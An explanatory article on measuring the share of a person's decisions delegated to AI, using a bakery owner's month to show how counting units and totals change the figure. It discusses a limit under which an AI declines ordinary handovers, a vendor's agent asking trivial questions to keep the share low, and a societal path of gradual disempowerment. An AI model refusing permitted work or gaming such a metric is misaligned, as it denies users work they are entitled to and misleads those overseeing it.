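# Measuring the cumulative share of decisions a person has delegated to AI

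## What a share-based limit on delegation is

A share-based limit on delegation is a proposed safeguard for people who let artificial intelligence (AI) make decisions on their behalf. Software tallies a person's decisions, calculates the proportion made by the AI, and compares it with a preset value, called the line. When the proportion reaches the line, the AI must warn the person, ask before going on, or decline to take on more. Most other restrictions on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of several steps, such as finding a flight and paying for it) concern single actions, such as spending money or deleting a file, while a share-based limit concerns all the decisions taken together. For example, an AI that would answer any single letter without comment could still decline the thousandth because it had already answered 999.

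### Small handovers and their sum

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) opens with a fictional example. One morning, an AI agent drafts a reply to Maya's landlord, rebooks her flight at a lower fare, flags a subscription she forgot to cancel and proposes a dinner. She approves all four. She hesitates only when the agent offers to write up her therapy journal, adjust her blood-pressure medication and negotiate her pay. She hesitates because of the kind of task, and nothing in the example prompts her to consider how many approvals she has given that year.

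The survey that follows also measures preferences task by task. Its 289 respondents, all US adults, each judged nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. Many wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final say. A person can hold that preference about every task and still end up, one task at a time, with an overall arrangement they would have rejected if offered it all at once.

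Nobody knows how often this happens. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) point out in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that most studies in the area measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and seldom observe people relying on AI in decisions that matter. A study by Anthropic, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, hints at drift. It found that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more freedom. But people ought to trust a tool more once they have learned where it is reliable, so the trend alone doesn't indicate a problem.

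Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to the worry. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They argue that single instances may look innocuous yet compound over time. Because privacy restrictions limited them to one transcript at a time, they did not observe this compounding.

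One objection to a share-based limit is that if each handover leaves a person better off, and the benefits simply add up, then a thousand handovers also leave the person better off, and a limit would only get in the way. The objection fails only if something that matters to the person depends on the total. One possibility is skill, since a shopkeeper who places only one order in ten herself may lose the feel for prices she needs to check the other nine. She may also care about running her own life, which handing over any single email does not affect. Philosophers discuss a similar problem in the puzzle of the self-torturer, who accepts one imperceptible increase in pain after another for money and ends up in so much pain that he would give all the money back to return to where he started.

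*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal reason why a good case for each handover in its own context is not a case for handing over everything. It proves that a rational person who would delegate every possible decision problem to an AI must regard its beliefs and values as almost perfectly in line with her own. Delegating in a particular context requires much less, because an AI with somewhat different values can still be the better choice there if it is more accurate or has more options. The result has limited bearing on shares, though, since a person might delegate 95% of the problems that actually arise without being willing to delegate every problem that could.

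Researchers have developed the same worry much further for whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. Competition now pushes firms and governments to replace people with machines that do the job better or more cheaply. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, but eventually the systems no longer need people and are less likely to serve their interests, even if no AI has seized anything. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar path, in which transfers of decisions that are each reasonable together weaken the institutions through which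 people challenge decisions and revise objectives. The personal case has the same structure but lower stakes, because a person who regrets her arrangement can usually cancel it next month, while a society that has dismantled the alternatives may not be able to go back.

### The terms and the formula

The *principal* is the person on whose behalf the AI acts and whose decisions are counted. A *decision* is a choice among options; Herrmann and colleagues model it as a set of options whose payoffs depend on how the world turns out. A *task* is a piece of work, and it may contain many decisions or hardly any. Ordering flour involves choosing a supplier, a quantity and a delivery day, while carrying the sacks indoors involves almost no choice. People mostly delegate tasks, and in doing so they also delegate the decisions those tasks contain.

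*Delegation* means that the AI makes the choice and the principal lets it stand. Using the AI to look something up does not count. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use the word only when a person adopts an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought than she would otherwise have given it. By this definition, a person can delegate a decision even if she carries it out herself.

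A *standing authorisation* is one grant of authority that covers many later decisions of the same kind, such as an instruction to reorder flour whenever the stock falls below 50 kilos. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that institutions delegate this way, by ratifying rules instead of approving every action. It proposes the same for AI agents through a "delegation envelope", the set of actions an agent may take without asking.

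With these terms in place, the delegated share is

S = Σ w·d / Σ w

The sign Σ means "add up over all the decisions in the period". Each decision has a degree of delegation, d, which runs from 0 (the principal decides) to 1 (the AI decides). A letter that the AI drafts and the principal rewrites might get 0.5. Each decision also has a weight, w, which sets how much it counts. The numerator multiplies each decision's weight by its d and adds up the results. The denominator adds up all the weights, including those of decisions the AI had no part in. S therefore lies between 0 and 1. If every weight is 1 and every d is either 0 or 1, S is the number of decisions the AI makes divided by the total number of decisions.

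Take Ana, who runs a bakery and makes 100 decisions a month with the help of an AI agent.

| Kind of decision | Decisions a month | AI decides | Ana decides | At stake in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | 60 | 60 | 0 | €10 |
| Supply orders | 25 | 20 | 5 | €200 |
| Prices and staff | 12 | 0 | 12 | €1,200 |
| Large commitments | 3 | 0 | 3 | €20,000 |

By plain count, the AI makes 60 + 20 = 80 of the 100 decisions, so S is 80%. That figure alone would suggest that Ana is an owner in name only. But in the same month she sets every price, makes every decision about her staff and signs every large contract, which would suggest an owner who has handed off her paperwork.

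### What the AI does at the line

Suppose the limit is 80%. The mildest response is to report, which means the AI tells Ana that she has reached the limit and then carries on. She loses nothing and can ignore the report.

A stronger response is for the AI to stop and ask Ana to confirm before it continues. How well this works depends largely on how often it asks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many requests for verification may start approving them by rule of thumb, and that a person can keep nominal authority over decisions without any real connection to the result. Ana might think about a single question when S first reaches 80%, but if the AI asked again at every later letter, the limit would train her to tap "yes" automatically, which is the habit it is meant to catch.

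The AI could also decline further handovers until the share falls. Only this response enforces the limit, but it is the hardest to justify, because Ana may want to delegate 80% of her decisions. Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not in itself disempowering and that adults sometimes choose to cede authority. The AI would also be refusing whatever Ana handed over next, however minor. Three quarters of what she hands over is correspondence, so the first refusal would most likely be a €10 letter. The envelope in *Toward a Science of Intent* avoids this problem because the agent assesses the action itself. It acts freely inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and either escalates or abstains outside it. In one version, the more severe the action, the surer the agent must be that it has authority. But an envelope doesn't track how much has already been delegated, as a share would.

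### The appeal of a share, and who has used one

Handing an eighty-first decision to the AI feels just like handing over the eightieth, but the share S rises each time. If Ana has 100 decisions of equal weight, each one she hands over raises S by one percentage point. In general, a full handover raises S by that decision's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Ana can therefore decide how high to let S go before she is offered any particular convenience. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar risk in armed forces, that human control may shrink too subtly for anyone to detect before people have ceded authority, and suggests methods akin to time-series forecasting as a remedy. Ana could keep a very simple time series by recording S each month.

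Unlike a raw count, a share also corrects for volume. If Ana has twice as many decisions of every kind in December, the number she delegates doubles from 80 to 160, but S stays the same. *Plotting the Tasks Users Delegate to AI is Key for Product Planning*, an essay on how to track the acceptance of AI, illustrates this with online shopping. When people buy online more often but the online share of their purchases stays flat, they are shopping more overall, not simply replacing in-store purchases with online ones. The essay recommends tracking the percentage of their tasks for which people use AI, but it sets no limit on that percentage.

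Political scientists used shares of this kind before AI agents existed. In *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) tested the charge that the US Congress abdicates its job to the executive. For each of 257 major postwar laws, they divided the number of major provisions that delegate authority to the executive by the total number of major provisions. This "delegation ratio" averaged 28%, which they took as evidence of restraint, especially because Congress usually attached conditions to what it delegated. But only 25 of the laws delegated nothing, so a critic could have counted laws instead of provisions and reported that nine in ten delegate authority.

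Local government planning shows how the share of delegated decisions can drift upward. The Scottish Government publishes a "delegation rate", the proportion of planning decisions made by appointed officers instead of elected councillors, which was 95.7% in 2017/18. In England the corresponding figure rose from around 70% in 2000–01 to 96% in 2023–24, according to *Future of Planning Committees* (2025), a case study by the countryside charity CPRE. The UK government's *Reform of planning committees* proposes two tiers rather than a percentage limit, so that elected committees can concentrate on complex or contentious development.

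Elsewhere, the share is used for comparison. The OECD's *Who makes key decisions in education systems?* (2018) reports the percentage of decisions about lower secondary schools that each level of government makes. On average across OECD countries, schools make 34%. The figure is based on a fixed list of 23 key decisions, which the OECD says does not capture every decision made in a school system.

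The nearest precedent for individuals is an index of women's empowerment in agriculture, which is unrelated to AI. The *Instructional Guide on the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index* (Alkire, Malapit and colleagues, 2013) scores a person on ten weighted indicators, including her say over crops, credit and household income. Her score is the weighted percentage of indicators on which she does well enough. It adds up what a person controls, whereas S adds up what she has handed over. For a later version of the index, the *WEAI Glossary* (2025) from IFPRI, the food policy institute that helped develop the index, gives a cutoff of 80%, or eight indicators out of ten, for counting someone as empowered. But researchers use that cutoff to classify survey respondents, and crossing it does not trigger any action. Several of the indicators, such as workload and satisfaction with leisure time,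 also do not measure decisions.

For AI itself, most published shares of decisions are forecasts. The research firm Gartner expects AI agents to augment or automate half of all business decisions by 2027, as IT Brief New Zealand reports, and to handle 15% of work decisions autonomously by 2028, as People Matters reports. The first figure must be higher largely because it includes decisions that AI only helps with. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, as one gauge of human control over the economy. Companies that want to cap their agents can also use other quantities. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes an "autonomy budget" for software agents, set in money, risk and human attention.

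Nobody appears to have defended a precise limit for an individual, such as that a person may safely delegate 60% of her decisions to an AI but not 70%. Kulveit and colleagues, who could use such a number for society as a whole, say that research is still needed to identify the thresholds beyond which human influence becomes critically compromised.

### The test: same conduct, same verdict

Whether the limit is set at 60 or 70 percent, it must give the same result for the same conduct. It is meant to respond to how much Ana has handed over, which is a fact about what she and the AI do. Suppose two honest bookkeepers record the same month at the bakery, with the same letters sent, the same flour ordered and the same lease signed by Ana herself. The limit should trigger on both records or on neither.

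The requirement is fairly weak, because the bookkeepers can arrive at different values of S as long as they agree on whether Ana is over the limit. If one gets 83% and the other 88%, both put her over a limit of 80%. Speed limits meet this requirement. A driver's speed is a different number in miles and in kilometres per hour, but the limit converts at the same rate, so the driver is over it in both units or in neither. It is less clear whether a limit on S can meet the requirement, because sixty letters could also be recorded as one decision to hand over the post, and no fixed rate converts one record into the other. The bookkeepers also would not always be neutral. In practice, the AI or the company that sells it would probably keep the tally, and if the wording of the entries could move Ana across the limit, whoever chose the wording could decide which side she fell on.

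## What counts as one decision

The two bookkeepers who record Ana's month can't work out a share until they agree on what counts as one decision. Suppose Ana reorders flour by tapping "confirm" on her phone. By tapping, she places an order with a mill, and by placing the order, she spends €200 and turns down a second mill that had sent her a quote. One bookkeeper might record this as one decision and the other as four.

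Philosophers have argued for decades over the same question about actions in general, namely how many things a person has done when she does one thing by doing another.

### One action or many

The standard example comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man moves his arm up and down on a pump handle. By doing this he operates the pump, refills a house's water supply and, because the water contains poison, poisons the people who live there. Anscombe says he performs one action with four descriptions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that she connects the descriptions through the question "Why?", and each answer redescribes what the man is already doing. When asked why he is moving his arm, he says he is pumping, and when asked why he is pumping, he says he is refilling the supply.

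For Anscombe, an action is intentional only under some descriptions. When Oedipus struck his father with a single blow, he intended to strike a man but not to strike his father. Similarly, if the mill's small print commits Ana to buy from it all year, she intended her one tap to order flour but not to commit her to a supplier. The bookkeepers would record the tap as one entry, but whether it looked like Ana's decision would depend on their wording.

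Donald Davidson agreed with Anscombe that one action can have several descriptions. In a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler, and he counts these as four descriptions of one action. He later proposed that two descriptions refer to the same event if and only if what they describe has exactly the same causes and effects. But he came to agree with the philosopher W. V. Quine that this test is circular. Causes and effects are themselves events, so anyone using the test to check whether two entries record the same decision would already have to know which events are the same.

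Alvin Goldman counts many actions where Anscombe and Davidson count one. His argument in *Action and Crime* (Goldman, 1994) starts from the principle that if two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other. He imagines a chess player, Jasper, who moves his queen, thereby checkmates his opponent, and thereby gives the opponent a heart attack. Jasper causes the heart attack by checkmating. If causing the heart attack were the same act as moving the queen, Jasper would also move his queen by checkmating, when in fact he checkmates by moving his queen. Goldman concludes that these are different acts. Ana, likewise, places an order by tapping but doesn't tap by placing an order. On Goldman's view she performs four acts, which form a tree. The tap is the root, the order branches from the tap, and the spending and the rejection of the second mill branch from the order.

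The legal philosopher Michael Moore objected that this way of counting makes even the laziest people very busy. Goldman replied that busyness is a matter of energy, exertion and attention, and has no simple relation to the number of acts a person performs. Goldman's list of acts is the longest, but even he doesn't treat its length as a measure of how much someone is doing. This is a problem for measuring delegation by counting, because recording four acts for the flour doesn't justify saying that Ana did four times as much.

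In practice, the two theories are easier to reconcile than they seem. Goldman allows only one act of each type on a given occasion. If John kisses Mary tenderly on the cheek, he performs one kissing and one tender kissing, but not two kissings. A ledger column for flour orders would therefore show one entry for Ana's tap under either theory. Goldman also points out that anyone who wants the smaller count can get it by counting each act tree once. Neither theory, however, determines which type of act the column should count.

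Courts have to choose such headings, and Goldman describes how their choice varies with the purpose. A man who drives drunk, too fast and on the wrong side of the road commits three offences in one stretch of driving. But a man who throws one punch should not be punished separately for battery and aggravated battery. A Pennsylvania court described the broader unit as a single "act, transaction, or episode". Judges can use two ways of counting because each serves a particular legal rule, but measuring a share of all Ana's decisions requires one way of counting that works for everything she does.

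Ordinary intuition doesn't settle what counts as one act either. Ulatowski (2008), in *How Many Theories of Act Individuation Are There?*, gave 75 undergraduates one of two versions of the pump story. The water carries a poison that kills the occupants of the house in one version and an antibiotic that cures them in the other. In both, the worker says he doesn't care and only wants to earn his pay. Of the students who read the poison version, 61% said that operating the pump and poisoning the occupants were the same thing, while 87% of those who read the antibiotic version said that operating the pump and saving the occupants were distinct.

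The students all came from introductory philosophy classes at one university, and a single pair of stories can't show how general the effect is. If it is general, honest bookkeepers might count the same flour order differently depending on whether the bread turned out well. Ulatowski also discusses the philosopher Carl Ginet, who regards the dispute as merely verbal. If Ginet is right, the bookkeepers couldn't settle who had counted correctly by learning more about actions, and they would have to adopt a convention.

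### Plans, habits and the size of a problem

Decisions are harder to count than actions, because a decision settles a question and one action can settle several. Ana's tap settles which mill will supply the flour, how much it will send and on which day, which makes three decisions. Neither Anscombe nor Goldman would count three by the arguments above. The mill and the day are separate parts of Ana's order, and she doesn't choose one *by* choosing the other.

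The order is also part of a larger plan. Michael Bratman argued in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* that people guide much of what they do by plans, which are partial and arranged in levels. They settle on an end first and work out the means later, within the limits the end imposes. Ana plans to keep the bakery open through the winter, so she needs a plan for supplies. That plan includes a weekly flour order, and the order needs a quantity. Someone counting her decisions could record one for the whole winter or several hundred for its details.

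The philosopher Elijah Millgram compares the actions in Anscombe's example to nested Russian dolls, and Ana's plans nest in a similar way. A ledger that listed both the winter plan and every order under it would count some of the same choices twice. Counting at only one level would avoid this but leave out somebody's contribution. If Ana makes the winter plan and the AI fills in the orders, counting only the plan would attribute every decision to Ana, while counting only the orders would attribute them all to the AI.

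Habits raise the same difficulty over time. If Ana has bought from the same mill every Monday for ten years, she may have made about 500 decisions, or she may have made one decision ten years ago and stuck to it. Bratman treats a general policy as a kind of intention, which a person applies as occasions arise without reconsidering it each time. The bookkeepers might reasonably enter Ana's policy once. But then, if the AI places 20 flour orders under one standing authorisation, they can't enter 20 decisions for it, because they would have entered only one for Ana if she had followed the same rule herself.

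The standard model in decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, fits problems of any size, so it doesn't settle what counts as one decision. Herrmann and colleagues also use this model. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage noted that someone who took the advice "look before you leap" to its logical extreme would consider every possible policy for the rest of her life, in every detail, and choose one now, after which she would never need to make another decision.

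Savage thought this ridiculous as practical advice. Real people isolate a manageable problem, which he called a small world, and ignore most of what could be connected with it. In one of his examples, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Savage's analysis covers those three options and two possible states of the egg, and leaves out any effect on later meals. Yet he admitted that he could not state criteria for selecting a small world, and he suspected that the choice was a matter of judgment and experience. Anyone counting decisions needs such criteria to tell where one decision ends and another begins.

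The same set of choices can correctly be counted as one decision or several. Suppose Ana is placing an order and can choose among two mills, three quantities and five delivery days. A bookkeeper could record three decisions, with two, three and five options, or one decision among 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 possible orders.

The bookkeepers could measure each decision by the logarithm of its number of options, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In base 2, the single decision among 30 orders measures about 4.9. The three separate decisions measure 1, 1.6 and 2.3, which also add up to 4.9, so splitting the order no longer changes the total. But they still have to agree on the options. If the mill accepts any whole number of kilos from 1 to 500 instead of three standard quantities, the choice of quantity goes from 1.6 to about 9, even if Ana gives it no more thought than before.

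### How many decisions about food

Research on eating provides the best evidence that a count of decisions depends on the question asked. Wansink and Sobal (2007), in *Mindless Eating*, asked adults to estimate how many decisions about food and drink they made in a day, then asked them 18 narrower questions, six each about meals, snacks and drinks. For example, participants estimated how many decisions they made at a typical meal about when, what, how much and where to eat, and with whom. The researchers multiplied these estimates by the number of meals, snacks and drinks each person reported in a day and added up the results.

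The average went from about 15 to well over 200, though accounts of the study differ on the figures. A draft of the paper from May 2006 gives 14.76 and 219.0 for 139 people, and Medical Xpress (2006) reported 15 and 221. An article by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *The myth of 200 daily food decisions*, gives 14.4 and 226.7 for 154 people. In the draft, the averages for snacks, meals and drinks add up to 231, not the stated total of 219. In every version, the itemised questions produced roughly 15 times as many decisions as the general one.

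Wansink and Sobal concluded that people are unaware of some 200 food decisions a day. Claassen, Mata and Hertwig (2025) dispute this in *The (mis-)measurement of food decisions*. They attribute the gap between answers to general and detailed questions to the subadditivity effect, a well-established tendency to give higher estimates of how often something happens when a question divides it into parts. Detailed prompts bring more occasions to mind, but somebody who leaves an occasion out of her answer to a general question may have thought about what she was doing and just not regarded it as a decision.

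The questionnaire's arithmetic also pushes the total up. Someone who has three meals, three snacks and six drinks a day, and reports only one decision under each of the five headings, gets an itemised total of 12 × 5 = 60, already four times the usual general estimate. Wansink and Sobal noticed that people tend to count only choices of food. Someone who hesitates at a vending machine and buys nothing would often not count that as a food decision. This suggests that participants and researchers meant different things by "decision", which the study never defined for participants.

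The study also relies on people's estimates of their own behaviour, and Claassen says nobody has tried to replicate it. Wansink later lost his academic position and had 18 articles retracted, though not this one, and the critique doesn't rest on his misconduct. These are good reasons to ignore the figure of 200 as a measure of how people eat. The evidence about counting is more secure, because it depends only on the same people having given such different totals for the same kind of day.

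Claassen and her colleagues considered producing a better number and decided against it. In *Beyond the 200 Food Decisions Myth*, an interview for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, she uses a sandwich to explain why. Eating one might be a single decision, or it might include decisions about whether to make or buy it, which bread and filling to have, and where to eat. It is also unclear whether a habit is a decision. She says that any number is arbitrary without a definition, and that repeating the original study would produce another arbitrary number that depended on the level of detail the researchers picked.

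Counting can still be useful within a narrow scope. Claassen recommends that researchers first fix the context, the unit, the period and the person who decides. In a study of snacking in front of the television, they could count each time someone reaches for a crisp, or they could look at the person who bought the crisps. Either choice can give a meaningful figure for that setting. Ana could do the same by counting the flour orders in March and noting who chose the mill for each. Measuring a share of all her decisions is much more ambitious, because it means adding flour orders, letters and leases together. Claassen's advice helps the bookkeepers count decisions of each kind, but it doesn't tell them how many letters should count as much as one lease.

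Software makes the problem worse because an AI agent can log each of its steps automatically, while Ana would have to remember what she decided. Her account would resemble an answer to the general food question, and the AI's log would resemble answers to the itemised ones. If detailed questions raised Ana's monthly count from 20 to 60 while the AI's stayed at 80, the share would drop from 80% to 80 ÷ 140, or 57%. Such splitting can in principle move a share anywhere between 0 and 100%, and here it would happen without anyone intending it.

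### Fixing the unit by place and time

Some political philosophers have faced a similar problem in trying to measure freedom. Hillel Steiner's 1983 essay *How Free* proposed dividing the number of actions open to a person by the sum of those actions and the ones that other people prevent, a ratio much like S. Charles Taylor objected that such counting ignores how much different freedoms matter. Steiner also had to decide what counts as one action, since a walk to the shop can be described in any number of ways and he could not count each description as a separate freedom.

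In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Ian Carter counts actions by treating them as physical events, made up of particular movements and objects at particular places and times. Two descriptions of the same movement at the same place and time therefore add only one action to the total. Because space and time can be divided endlessly, Carter proposed dividing them into units of equal size and measuring how much action is available in those units. The size of the unit is arbitrary, but a smaller unit increases the numerator and the denominator together, so the share stays the same, just as a garden covers 30% of a plot whether the areas are measured in square metres or square centimetres.

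If delegation were measured on an even grid of this kind, the bookkeepers could no longer split the AI's entries while leaving Ana's whole, because any finer division would apply to both. A limit on the share would then hold whatever unit they chose, as a speed limit does.

The size of a movement has very little to do with the decision behind it. Ana signs a €20,000 contract in a few seconds and spends an hour carrying sacks of flour. Her finger moves the same distance whether she taps to approve a letter or a lease, and she doesn't move at all when she decides to leave her prices alone. If decisions were measured by place and time, her share of the month's decisions would mostly reflect her physical labour.

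The AI's decisions fit the grid even less well. They happen on computer chips, probably in a distant data centre, and take very little time. If the company that runs the AI moved it to faster chips, its decisions would take less time and its share would fall, even though it still chose the same mills and wrote the same letters. The bookkeepers could instead measure the physical results of each decision, such as the flour that moves from the mill to the bakery. That would help them weigh a decision by the size of its effect, but they would still need to know where one decision ends and the next begins.

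Steiner and Carter set out to measure the actions available to a person, and a physical grid suits that purpose because actions take up space and time. But two decisions can involve identical movements and differ only in what the person chose and what she could have chosen instead.

### Tool calls, sessions and work tasks

People who build and study AI systems use units that are easier to record. The smallest common one is the *tool call*, a single request from an AI model to another program. An agent might make five tool calls to reorder Ana's flour: one to read the stock file, two to fetch prices from two mills, one to place the order and one to enter the cost in the accounts. Tool calls are the closest AI equivalent to the bodily movements at the root of Goldman's trees, and software can log each one with its exact time.

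A tool call is a poor unit of decision because one call can settle nothing or several things at once. Four of the five calls only read or record information, while the call that places the order settles the mill, the quantity and the day. The number of calls also depends on how the developer built the tools. If she combined the two price requests into one, the agent would make four calls and buy the same flour. When Ana phones the mill herself, she makes no tool calls, so a share of tool calls would leave out her decisions.

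A *session* is a continuous period of work with an AI, usually from opening a conversation to closing it. Anthropic's finding about automatic approval in Claude Code uses this unit. It suits studies of how people set up their tools, because a user often picks an approval setting for a whole session. But a session in which the agent answers one letter counts the same as one in which it answers 60. Ana could also change the number of sessions just by leaving the program open overnight.

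Economists who study automation usually count *work tasks* from a list. The standard source is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US jobs and the tasks in each. Unlike tool calls and sessions, these tasks exist whether a person or an AI does them, so they can be counted in both the numerator and the denominator of a share. But many of them are very broad. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that one task listed for computer researchers, analysing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, could describe almost everything an AI engineer does.

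Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore wrote its own list of more than 60 tasks involved in research at leading AI companies, and rated from 0 to 5 how far AI automates each. Its researchers split a task if it had parts that would plausibly be automated at very different times. They hope an improved version of the list could show how the fraction of automated tasks changes over time, which would be the same general kind of share as S.

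"Reorder flour" becomes three units under Epoch AI's rule. The first is noticing that stock is low, which software can already do. The second is choosing a quantity, which takes a sales forecast that an AI may do well once it has a year of records. The third is choosing the mill, which may depend on Ana's long acquaintance with the miller, and she might keep that choice for many years. Typing the mill's address and pressing "send" stay together, because any AI that can do one can do the other.

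This rule improves on splitting at will because it gives the bookkeepers a reason to stop dividing and breaks up mixed tasks in which an AI does one part and a person does another. More entries then belong clearly to Ana or the AI, and fewer need a disputed degree of delegation between 0 and 1. Ana could adapt the rule by splitting a task whenever she would be willing to hand over one part well before another.

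Someone still has to judge when AI will be able to do each part, and how far apart two dates must be to count as very different. If one bookkeeper expects AI to choose mills well next year and the other expects that to take ten years, they will divide the order differently. Epoch AI acknowledges that other levels of detail are possible. Its list is more detailed for tasks that call for "taste", such as judging whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

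That extra detail makes sense for a forecaster, who wants to examine the uncertain parts closely, but it makes those parts count for more in an unweighted share. If AI does five of ten tasks and people do the five that require taste, AI's share is 50%. If the researchers then split each taste task in two, the share falls to 5 ÷ 15, or 33%, because they divided the human work more finely.

The list also has to change as the work changes. Epoch AI notes that AI systems may not need to write each other memos summarising their findings, as human researchers do, so a task can disappear when AI takes over the work around it. If Ana's agent orders through the mill's website, nobody has to decide when to phone the miller. If she revised her list every year, she could not tell how much of a rise in S came from handing over more decisions and how much from the new list. If she kept the old list, she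 could compare one year with the next, but more and more of its entries would be out of date.

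## Which decisions belong in the total

Even if the two bookkeepers agree that a flour order counts as one decision, they still have to agree on which decisions to list. The list sets the denominator of S, so changing it can change the share a lot even if what Ana delegates stays the same.

Published figures often come without a list of the decisions counted. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reported that 62% of UK business leaders use AI to make most of their decisions, based on a survey by Confluent, which sells software for handling live data. *UK leaders back data streaming engineers for faster AI* (Salivio, 2026) describes what seems to be the same survey, for which a market research agency questioned 200 owners, chief executives and other senior executives in the second half of 2025.

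The 62% is a share of leaders, and the only information about their decisions is the word "majority". Suppose a chief executive lets AI answer 150 of her 200 emails and makes ten decisions about hiring and investment herself. She should answer yes if she counts every email as a decision, because AI then makes 71% of the 210, but no if she counts only the ten. Ana, who delegated 80 of 100 decisions, could also answer yes.

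The wording varies too. Confluent's own page, *Quick Thinking 2.0*, omits the word "majority", reporting that 62% of leaders use AI to make their decisions and that 59% still frequently rely on gut instinct. So at least 21% of the leaders must have agreed to both, perhaps with different decisions in mind. Decision Marketing's *British bosses now ask AI whether they should use AI* contrasts the 62% with government figures showing that only one in six UK businesses uses AI. Both can be true, because the 62% is a share of 200 senior executives, while the government figures cover businesses of every size.

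### Decisions that other people make, or nobody makes

Ana's accountant decides which expenses to claim, how to write off the oven and when to file the tax return. Suppose these come to 50 decisions a month. They concern Ana's money, but she didn't make them even before she had an AI. If the bookkeepers include them in the total, S falls from 80% to 80 ÷ 150, or 53%. With a limit of 80%, Ana has therefore reached it only if the bookkeepers leave the accountant's decisions out.

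Suppose Ana now gives the accountant's work to the AI. On the longer list, S jumps from 53% to 130 ÷ 150, or 87%, although she still makes the same 20 decisions. Whether the jump matters depends on the purpose of the limit. If the purpose is to preserve her skills, the jump doesn't matter, because she never did the books. If it is to keep her in charge of her own affairs, the jump may matter a little, since the accountant would probably have phoned her about anything odd. If the worry is the one Kulveit and colleagues raise about whole societies, the jump does matter, because a machine now makes decisions that a person used to make.

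Once other people are on the list, S no longer measures how much Ana decides. Before the accountant leaves, the AI makes 53% of the 150 decisions, the accountant makes 33% and Ana makes 13%. Ana could stay under a limit on S while deciding almost nothing, as long as other people made enough of the decisions. The accountant may also use AI. If it makes 40 of her 50 decisions, AI makes 120 of the 150 in total, or 80%, possibly without Ana knowing.

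Marriage complicates the list further. If Ana's husband has always handled the family's insurance, his decisions resemble the accountant's. But if they choose a holiday together, the choice belongs on both their lists, or half on each. If he then lets an AI choose for him, part of a decision on Ana's list has passed to an AI without her doing anything.

Defaults are harder still, because there is no obvious place to stop listing them. Ana's electricity contract renews itself, and her pension contributions stay at the rate the provider set. She also doesn't change banks, sell the oven or move the shop, though she could. Counting 400 defaults like these would make S 80 ÷ 500, or 16%, and counting another 400 would lower it to 9%.

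Leaving out all defaults would be simpler, as would including a default only when something presents Ana with the choice, such as a renewal letter. An annual letter would add one decision a year. But an agent might check electricity prices every day and switch whenever it found a better deal. Its log would then contain 365 decisions a year, although Ana had handed over at most one, which she usually ignored.

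### Decisions that exist because an AI can make them

Comparing suppliers used to take Ana an afternoon on the phone, so she rarely did it. With an agent, it takes her almost no time. Suppose the agent starts comparing suppliers for every ingredient and makes 900 new small choices a month, such as whether to request a quote, which of two yeasts is better value, and whether a cheaper delivery is worth waiting a day for. Ana still makes 20 decisions herself, but the AI now makes 80 + 900 = 980 out of 1,000, so S rises from 80% to 98%.

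Ana would now exceed a 90% limit, even though she still makes every decision she made the month before. This differs from the bookkeepers' dispute over how to describe one flour order, because the agent is actually doing more. It is still unclear whether the extra work takes more away from Ana.

If the AI makes A decisions and Ana makes H, S equals A ÷ (A + H), which approaches 100% as A grows, whatever H is. Ana therefore has no good way to bring S back under the limit. To return it to 80%, she would have to make 245 decisions a month instead of 20. A software company could keep S low by having its agent ask her trivial questions. If the original agent asked her 100 a month, about things like the colour of a ribbon or the font on a price tag, S would fall from 80% to 80 ÷ 200, or 40%.

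This kind of inflation has already affected figures for AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines how these companies delegate their own research to AI agents. It argues that agents now work so fast and produce so much that any ratio of human to AI activity will probably be inflated and a poor guide to how much people have delegated. For example, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text, which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Measured by volume of text, the human share would be close to zero even if people had made every important choice.

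Pistillo and colleagues also report that AI writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, while people at the leading companies still set the broad direction of research and approve the most consequential steps. Ana's month has the same pattern: the AI share is near 100%, but she still decides about the lease. However, Pistillo and colleagues don't estimate how much of the agents' work is new. An agent replaces a human contribution only if it writes code that an engineer would otherwise have written.

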